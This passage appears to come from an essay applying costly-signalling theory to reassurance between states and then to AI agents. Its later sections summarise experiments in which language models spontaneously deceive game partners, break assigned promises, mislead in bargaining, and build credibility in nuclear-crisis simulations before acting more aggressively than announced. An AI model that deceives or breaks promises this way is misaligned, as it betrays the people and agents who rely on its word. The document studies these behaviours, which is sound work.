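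Too much political risk to a leader can also weaken reassurance. In 1988, American officials believed that Gorbachev was sincere but feared that hardliners would overthrow him and reverse his policies. Wheeler and colleagues distinguish between trusting a leader's intentions and trusting the leader's capacity to keep a promise. Suppose a receiver is 90 per cent sure that the present leader is a security seeker, but thinks there is an even chance that a successor will soon take over, and only a 10 per cent chance that the successor would be a security seeker. The probability that it will be dealing with a security seeker is then 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 50 per cent.

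A receiver can trust a leader more without being much more confident about what the state will do, since others may take power, as Soviet hardliners tried to do in August 1991. This may explain why Bowen finds that the 1988 cut did not change officials' overall view of Soviet intentions, while Kydd finds that trust was rising.

Experience, as well as political risk, could explain Bowen's results. Officials disbelieved the three earliest gestures but believed five of the six later ones, so they may have learned to read Soviet behaviour better. The two agreements of 1972 make a useful comparison because the same leaders signed both in the same week. The Americans believed the agreement that limited weapons but not the one that listed principles of good conduct, as ordinary signalling theory would predict.

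It's also difficult to separate how risky observers think a gesture is from whether they believe it. Khrushchev faced opposition in 1956 as well. When the American disarmament negotiator Harold Stassen suggested the Soviet military would resist a large cut, Khrushchev replied that "the Soviet government would handle its generals". Officials in Washington nevertheless saw a leader acting out of weakness. They may have noticed political courage only when they were already inclined to believe the gesture.

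Bowen treats all nine gestures as sincere and leaves out Stalin's because his intentions remain too uncertain. The study can therefore show when American officials wrongly rejected a sincere gesture, but not when they would have believed a false one.

In principle, political risk could help expose mimicry. An expansionist can privately tell its generals that a concession is a trick, so they should be less angry about it than a security seeker's generals would be. But the receiver would have to know that the generals' anger was real, and some expansionists are powerful enough at home to ignore it.

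### Hitler's peace speeches and the pact with Poland

Germany under Adolf Hitler is an unusually well-documented case of mimicry because Hitler described his reasoning in private. On 3 February 1933, four days after becoming chancellor, he told senior commanders that Germany might use its future military power to conquer living space in the east. According to General Curt Liebmann's notes, Hitler warned that Germany would be in the most danger while it was rebuilding its forces, and that France, if it had real statesmen, would attack before Germany was ready.

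Hitler said publicly that he wanted peace. In a speech to the German parliament on 17 May 1933, he offered to abolish Germany's armed forces if its neighbours abolished theirs. He risked little by making this offer, since he could be confident that they would refuse.

Germany's non-aggression pact with Poland was a more substantial gesture. On 26 January 1934, the two governments promised not to use force against each other for ten years. German governments had resented the Polish border since 1919, and Hitler's foreign minister, Konstantin von Neurath, had told the cabinet in April 1933 that an understanding with Poland was neither possible nor desirable.

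Yet the pact required Hitler to give up almost nothing that he could have used at the time. The Treaty of Versailles limited the German army to 100,000 men, and although Germany had begun to rearm in secret, it was in no position to attack Poland, whose army was more than twice that size. The pact didn't require Germany to recognise the border or set a penalty for breaking the agreement. In return, it made a joint attack by France and Poland less likely while Germany rearmed, and it weakened France's alliances. An expansionist state therefore had good reason to copy the reassuring gesture of a security seeker.

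The Polish leader, Józef Piłsudski, accepted the pact with Germany without relying on it. He reportedly told colleagues in March 1934 that good relations with Germany might last another four years. Poland kept its alliance with France and extended its non-aggression pact with the Soviet Union. Hitler renounced the German pact in April 1939 and invaded Poland that September.

Hitler may not have planned from the start to betray Poland in particular, since he later tried to recruit it as a junior partner against the Soviet Union. But he admitted to the wider deception on 10 November 1938, when he told a private meeting of German journalists that circumstances had forced him to talk almost solely of peace for years, because this had allowed Germany to rearm.

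The pact also shows a weakness in using domestic opposition as a test. Hitler would have passed, since he defied his own diplomats. But their disapproval was little evidence of his intentions, because it posed no serious threat to him and he valued the time he was gaining far more than their support.

Historians can be confident about this case largely because Germany went to war and lost, and its enemies captured its records. An expansionist that waited decades for an opportunity that never came might look just like a security seeker in the historical record, so historians can't tell from the known cases how common mimicry is.

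### China in the early 2000s

American officials had no such evidence about China in the early 2000s. China joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001 and cut its tariffs. From 2003 it hosted talks on North Korea's nuclear programme, and in 2004 it settled the last disputed parts of its border with Russia. Chinese officials and scholars began to speak of a "peaceful rise".

Both a security seeker and an expansionist had good reason to do all this. For an expansionist, trade would make China richer and pay for a stronger army, and quiet borders would let it concentrate on growth. The American economy was about eight times as large as China's in 2001, so an early confrontation would have been hopeless. If 95 per cent of security seekers and 90 per cent of expansionists would have behaved as China did, a receiver that began with a trust of 0.5 should have raised it only to 0.51.

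Yoder adds that a state may be reassuring on some issues while trying to look determined on others, giving China as an example. The United States was bargaining with China over Taiwan while unsure whether China would support or challenge the rules of the world economy. In 2005, China passed a law authorising force if Taiwan seceded. The law showed determination over Taiwan but was little guide to what China wanted elsewhere, just as China's compliance with trade rules was little guide to what it would do to Taiwan.

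In September 2005, US Deputy Secretary of State Robert Zoellick urged China to become a "responsible stakeholder" in the international system and warned that doubts about how it would use its power would lead the United States and others to hedge. That was a reasonable conclusion, because China's behaviour was consistent with both an expansionist state and a security seeker.

China later became more assertive, most visibly when it built military bases on reefs in the South China Sea from about 2013. Many Americans concluded that its earlier cooperation had been insincere. That may be true, but China's later conduct doesn't prove it, because by then the country had a new leader and much more power, and its aims may have changed. China may also have had less reason to reassure others, whatever its aims. In Yoder's theory, a state has such a reason only while others can protect themselves in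 ways that hurt it. In 2001, the United States could have done China great harm by restricting trade, but China later became less vulnerable to such measures.

### NATO's price of admission

A receiver can demand an informative gesture instead of waiting for a sender to choose one. In a 2001 article on NATO enlargement, Kydd treated the alliance's entry conditions as a burden that the receiver imposes on the sender. After the Cold War, NATO expected applicants from Central and Eastern Europe to establish democratic government and civilian control of the armed forces, to treat minorities fairly and to settle disputes with their neighbours peacefully.

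A security seeker would want many of these reforms anyway, but a government that hoped to recover lost territory would have to give up its main ambition. Hungary, for example, had large ethnic Hungarian minorities across its borders. It accepted those borders in treaties with Slovakia in 1995 and Romania in 1996, and joined NATO in 1999 with Poland and the Czech Republic. NATO passed over Slovakia, whose government under Vladimír Mečiar had a poor democratic record, and admitted it in 2004, after his party had lost power.

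Entry requirements below the separating window would have let in states that might quarrel with their neighbours from inside the alliance, and requirements above it would have turned away good members. NATO was well placed to set requirements because membership was valuable and it could refuse any applicant without endangering itself, but few receivers can demand so much from a powerful rival.

One weakness of the arrangement is that applicants bear most of the burden before they join. The North Atlantic Treaty has no procedure for expelling a member, so a government that meets the conditions and later abandons them keeps its place. The conditions therefore work mainly as a sunk cost and do much less to constrain members after they join.

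Kydd also emphasised that enlargement could build trust between NATO and its new members while making Russia more suspicious of the alliance. Russia could not be sure whether NATO was expanding to stabilise the region or to gain an advantage. In 1997, NATO tried to reassure Russia by stating that it had no intention, plan or reason to put nuclear weapons on the territory of new members. But NATO saw no need for such weapons there, so it gave up almost nothing by making the statement, and Russia had little reason to find it more convincing than Eisenhower had found Khrushchev's first cuts.

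## Evidence on AI agents

AI may make some signals that once took effort almost as easy to send as NATO's statement about nuclear weapons. A thoughtful letter used to take hours to write, so it was some evidence that the writer was serious, but a language model can now produce one in seconds. AI agents have also begun to bargain and make promises themselves, so it matters whether they mimic reassuring gestures as expansionists do and whether they believe one another.

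### When AI makes a signal cheaper

Immorlica, Lucier and Slivkins (2024), in *Generative AI as Economic Agents*, consider a professor who recommends students to an employer. Half the students are strong and half are typical, and only the professor knows which are which. Writing a strong letter lowers the professor's payoff by 4, while writing a weak one leaves it unchanged. The professor gains 10 if the employer hires a strong student and 6 if it hires a typical one. The employer gains 1 by hiring a strong student and loses 2 by hiring a typical one, so it will hire only if it is at least two-thirds sure that the student is strong.

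Mimicry here means writing a strong letter for a typical student. A cost of 4 is too low to prevent it, because the professor gains 6 if the student gets the job. In equilibrium, all the strong students and half of the typical ones get strong letters, which keeps the employer's confidence that a student with a strong letter is strong at exactly two thirds. The employer hires these students two thirds of the time, so the professor's expected gain from a false letter equals its cost (6 × 2/3 = 4).

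Suppose AI cuts the cost of a strong letter to 1. If employers still acted on two thirds of strong letters, a false one would bring a net gain of 3 (6 × 2/3 − 1), so every typical student would get one and employers would do better to ignore letters. In the new equilibrium, employers act on one strong letter in six, so the expected gain from a false letter equals its cost (6 × 1/6 = 1).

| | Strong letter costs 4 | Strong letter costs 1 |
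|---|---|---|
| Typical students who get a strong letter | 50% | 50% |
| Strong letters that employers act on | 67% | 17% |
| Professor's net gain from an honest strong letter | 2.67 | 0.67 |

As in the one-gesture model, the cost affects how often receivers trust the gesture, not how often impostors copy it. Out of 100 students, employers hire about 33 strong and 17 typical ones before the change and about 8 strong and 4 typical ones after it, breaking even both times. The professor saves 3 on every strong letter but still loses overall, and would be better off giving up AI if employers could verify this.

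This example assumes that the letter has a fixed length. If professors could keep adding detail until a letter cost 6, they could still prove that a student was strong. With AI, the letter would have to contain four times as much detail to reach that cost.

*The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) shows that AI can raise the cost of this kind of proof if it helps weaker senders more than stronger ones. In the running example, suppose AI lowers the cost of each unit of a gesture from 0.5 to 0.2 for a security seeker and from 1 to 0.3 for an expansionist. The smallest convincing gesture then rises from 1.5 units to 5. A security seeker's total cost of making that gesture rises from 0.75 to 1, which is the full value of trust to it.

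Applicants in Vaccari's model can also provide evidence that AI is less able to help with, such as a supervised work trial. Enough of this evidence deters imitators by itself, however easy writing becomes. But if employers require more of it, a company that sells AI assistance may respond by serving weaker applicants instead of stronger ones, and employers can end up knowing less about who is qualified.

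#### Effort and understanding

Wojtowicz and DeDeo use the term "mental proof" for an observable action that certifies something about a person's mind, such as a sincere intention. Some mental proofs work because they take effort, and others because only someone with the right knowledge could produce them. A good apology takes effort, and its details show that the writer understands the harm. AI can supply both the effort and the details, so it weakens both kinds of evidence.

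In an experiment that Wojtowicz and DeDeo cite, people found apologies less sincere, and were less willing to forgive, when the writer had relied heavily on AI. Using it only to correct spelling and grammar made no difference. Readers who don't know how the writer used AI have to discount every apology, including those written without help. Wojtowicz and DeDeo expect the harm to fall mostly on people who can't rely on a reputation or on institutions that enforce honesty. Rival states are often in that position, but their most convincing gestures involve giving up weapons or territory, and AI does not reduce those losses.

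#### Evidence from a job market

*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers apply with a short written proposal and a price. Before language models were widely used, workers who put more effort into an application wrote proposals better tailored to the job and were more likely to complete the job successfully. A proposal that was one standard deviation more tailored improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting the price by $26, when prices ranged from $30 to $250. After language models spread, employers' willingness to pay for tailoring fell sharply, and tailoring no longer predicted whether a worker would complete the job successfully.

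The employers' response fits the recommendation-letter example, but the signal's loss of predictive power does not. In the example, a strong letter remains just as reliable after AI arrives, because employers become less willing to act on it, which limits mimicry. On Freelancer.com, the signal seems to have stopped being informative, as it would in a pooling equilibrium.

Galdin and Silbert also used data from before language models to simulate the market without signalling. Employers in the simulation hired the most able fifth of workers 19 per cent less often and the least able fifth 14 per cent more often. These figures come from simulating a complete loss of the signal, not from measuring a change in actual hiring.

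### Promises that cost nothing

In *Do Large Language Models Exhibit Spontaneous Rational Deception?*, Taylor and Bergen (2025) tested eight language models in an experiment where they could mislead another player. In the basic version, the model secretly chose one of two actions, then sent the other player a message in its own words before that player chose. Nobody told the models to deceive. Taylor and Bergen counted a trial as deceptive if the message named one action and the model had chosen the other.

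They ran each version 144 times per model. The games were the stag hunt, Matching Pennies, in which one player wins only when the other loses, and a game that paid nothing whatever the players did. Taylor and Bergen also ran Matching Pennies with the message arriving after the other player had chosen, and with a reminder that lying is morally wrong. The models deceived at these rates:

| Model | Matching Pennies | Stag hunt | No payoffs | Message too late | Reminder |
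|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 0% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku | 1% | 5% | 1% | 0% | 1% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 5% | 8% | 6% | 1% | 4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 16% | 13% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus | 22% | 6% | 3% | 3% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet | 28% | 22% | 7% | 9% | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 28% | 24% | 3% | 3% | 10% |
| Llama 3 70B | 49% | 42% | 22% | 17% | 40% |

The last five models deceived much less when nothing was at stake or when the message came too late to matter, so their false messages were not just random errors. The reminder eliminated deception in GPT-4 Turbo but had little effect on Llama 3 70B.

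The stag hunt results are the most relevant to reassurance, because both players have the preferences of security seekers. In 164 of the 172 deceptive trials, the model chose the safe action and then announced the cooperative one. Frightened security seekers do the same in Baliga and Sjöström's game-theoretic model, so a false promise to cooperate does not prove that an agent is expansionist.

More recent models also often break promises. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (April 2026), Shi, Zhang and colleagues tested nine models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, in six games with three to five players. They told each model what it and the others had publicly promised to do, then asked it to choose an action that would maximise its own outcome. The models broke their promises in 56.6 per cent of cases on average, ranging from 29 per cent for Qwen3-30B to 68 per cent for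 Gemini 3 Flash.

Many of these broken promises harmed nobody. Models broke their promises 73 per cent of the time when they could profit without making the group worse off, and 38 per cent of the time when they could profit only at the group's expense. In most models, the written reasoning behind most broken promises showed little sign that the model had noticed it was breaking one.

Shi and colleagues assigned the promises, so their results show how weakly a free promise constrains these models, but not how often a model would choose to make a false one. A receiver that relied on the promise would be no safer if the model broke it through inattention rather than deliberately.

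### Lies in bargaining

Bargaining experiments can show whether models mislead each other and whether they profit from it, although bargainers usually gain by exaggerating a conflict of interest rather than hiding one. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, May 2026) reports such experiments with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5-9B.

Two copies of the same model haggled over a cheap item such as a bag of rice. The seller had a lowest acceptable price and the buyer a highest one, and these limits always allowed a deal. In some trials, one side knew both limits, while the other knew its own limit and only a range for its partner's. The sides exchanged offers and messages for up to six rounds. A language model then rated the informed side's honesty and the uninformed side's credulity from 0 to 4.

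The informed agents averaged between 1.0 and 1.3 for honesty, which means they usually misled their partner without lying outright. The uninformed agents averaged between 2.2 and 2.7 for credulity, slightly above the midpoint. Yet the uninformed agents got the better deal with every model, taking between 58 and 70 per cent of the available gains. They often opened with an offer beyond their partner's true limit, and the informed agents, which knew that a deal was possible, tended to settle too easily.

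Training made deception more profitable. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, to earn as much as possible from each bargain. Its honesty fell by 0.35 points when they trained it as a buyer and by up to 0.72 when they trained it as a seller, although they never rewarded deception itself. One trained seller pushed the average price above the buyer's limit, so the buyer lost money. In one test, the trained buyer lost nearly all of its price advantage when it could no longer send messages. The result comes from a single small model with its reasoning mode turned off, but it suggests that developers could unintentionally produce a mimic by rewarding an agent only for what it earns.

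### Reliable until the stakes rise

In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, February 2026), Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played rival nuclear powers in 21 crisis games. The models could build reputations over many turns. On each turn, both sides publicly announced an intended action and privately chose a real one. They gave up nothing by making these announcements, which didn't have to be true.

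Claude's actions matched its announcements 84 per cent of the time when the stakes were low. Once a crisis reached nuclear levels, it usually acted more aggressively than it had announced. Its opponents still rated its recent credibility as high about half the time and as low only 8 per cent of the time. In Kydd's two-round model, expansionists also behave well while the stakes are low, so a receiver should learn little from good behaviour at that stage.

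Payne interprets Claude's early reliability as a deliberate attempt to build trust, and argues that GPT-5.2 exploited its reputation for restraint. In one game, GPT-5.2 showed restraint for 18 turns, then launched a large nuclear campaign just before a deadline. The deadline may have changed its incentives. As with China's conduct after the early 2000s, later aggression doesn't prove that the earlier restraint was insincere.

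Payne also gave the models eight options for making real concessions, from a minimal one to complete surrender, but no model ever chose any of them. The most conciliatory action they took was to return to the starting position, which accounted for 6.9 per cent of their choices. The experiment therefore provides no evidence on how models respond when a rival makes such a concession.

### Contracts work better than reputations

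If a promise that requires no sacrifice to make is weak evidence, agents may do better by changing the rewards for keeping it. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues compared several ways of doing this in *CoopEval* (April 2026). They told six models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, to each maximise their own points in four games, including the prisoner's dilemma, where selfish play leaves everyone worse off.

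In some trials, the same agents met repeatedly. In others, they changed partners each round but could see a new partner's record, and sometimes the records of the agents that partner had met. A mediator could also act for the agents that delegated to it, cooperating only if enough agents delegated. Agents could also sign contracts requiring payments that depended on each agent's actions. The agents proposed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on which to use.

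The table shows the share of the possible gains from cooperation that the agents achieved, from 0 per cent if everyone defected to 100 per cent if everyone cooperated. The last column shows the result after a simulation in which users kept switching to the models that earned the most.

| Arrangement | All models equally common | After users switch |
|---|---|---|
| Single encounter | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, with partners' partners' records | 23% | not tested |
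| Reputation, with partners' records only | 32% | not tested |
| Repeated encounters | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

The contracts are a form of tied hands, so they can make cooperation safe without revealing what kind of agent a partner is. The experimental software applied every contract automatically. AI agents trading on the same platform might have this advantage too, but rival states usually lack it.

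Reputation worked poorly partly because the models cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no record. A selfish agent has good reason to build a cooperative record, which justifies some caution but doesn't explain why a good record was worse than none. The models defected 80 to 100 per cent of the time against partners that had defected in the previous round.

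The low score for repeated encounters is due more to the mix of models than to repetition itself. Once the more successful models had displaced the others, repetition did almost as well as contracts, without needing anyone to enforce an agreement.

Tewolde and colleagues also ran a stag hunt, in which GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 often failed to choose the better outcome. So even agents with the preferences of security seekers may fail to cooperate.

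### An experiment still to be done

Searches of recent preprints have found no experiment in which AI agents have hidden types and can give up some of their payoff to make conciliatory gestures. In CoopEval, every agent had the same instructions and the payoffs were public, so there were no hidden types for a gesture to reveal. In the studies by Taylor and Bergen, Shi and colleagues, and Payne, agents did not have to give up any payoff to make promises or announcements.

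Other recent experiments contain parts of the missing design. *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (2025) describes a simulation in which a language-model agent can pay to punish a selfish player, to test whether punishing makes the agent seem more trustworthy. Punishment is a costly signal, but hardly a conciliatory one. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) gives agents different goals to represent different social preferences, which is one way to create distinct types of agent.

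Two studies examine free messages between agents. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (November 2026), copies of Gemma 3 12B meet 30 times, and some malicious agents may pretend to be cooperative. The software reverses one action in ten at random, so an agent can't be sure whether a partner meant to defect. In *When Numbers Start Talking* (October 2026), Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues reported that messages changed the payoffs of four models in most of the games they played, but in no predictable pattern. An experimenter would therefore need to test several models before drawing general conclusions.

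In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (August 2026), experimenters calculate how similarly two agents make decisions and tell both agents the score. The agents make no reassuring gestures that an expansionist could copy, but they need someone they both trust who can measure the similarity.

The missing experiment could give some agents stag hunt payoffs and others prisoner's dilemma payoffs, keep these payoffs private, and let each agent sacrifice points before playing. Under the one-gesture model, raising the sacrifice at low trust should make receivers more trusting but shouldn't reduce mimicry until the sacrifice reaches the minimum separating cost. Receivers might instead ignore small sacrifices, as Quek's human subjects ignored small sunk costs, or be unconvinced by even large ones, as the models in CoopEval were by a record of cooperation.
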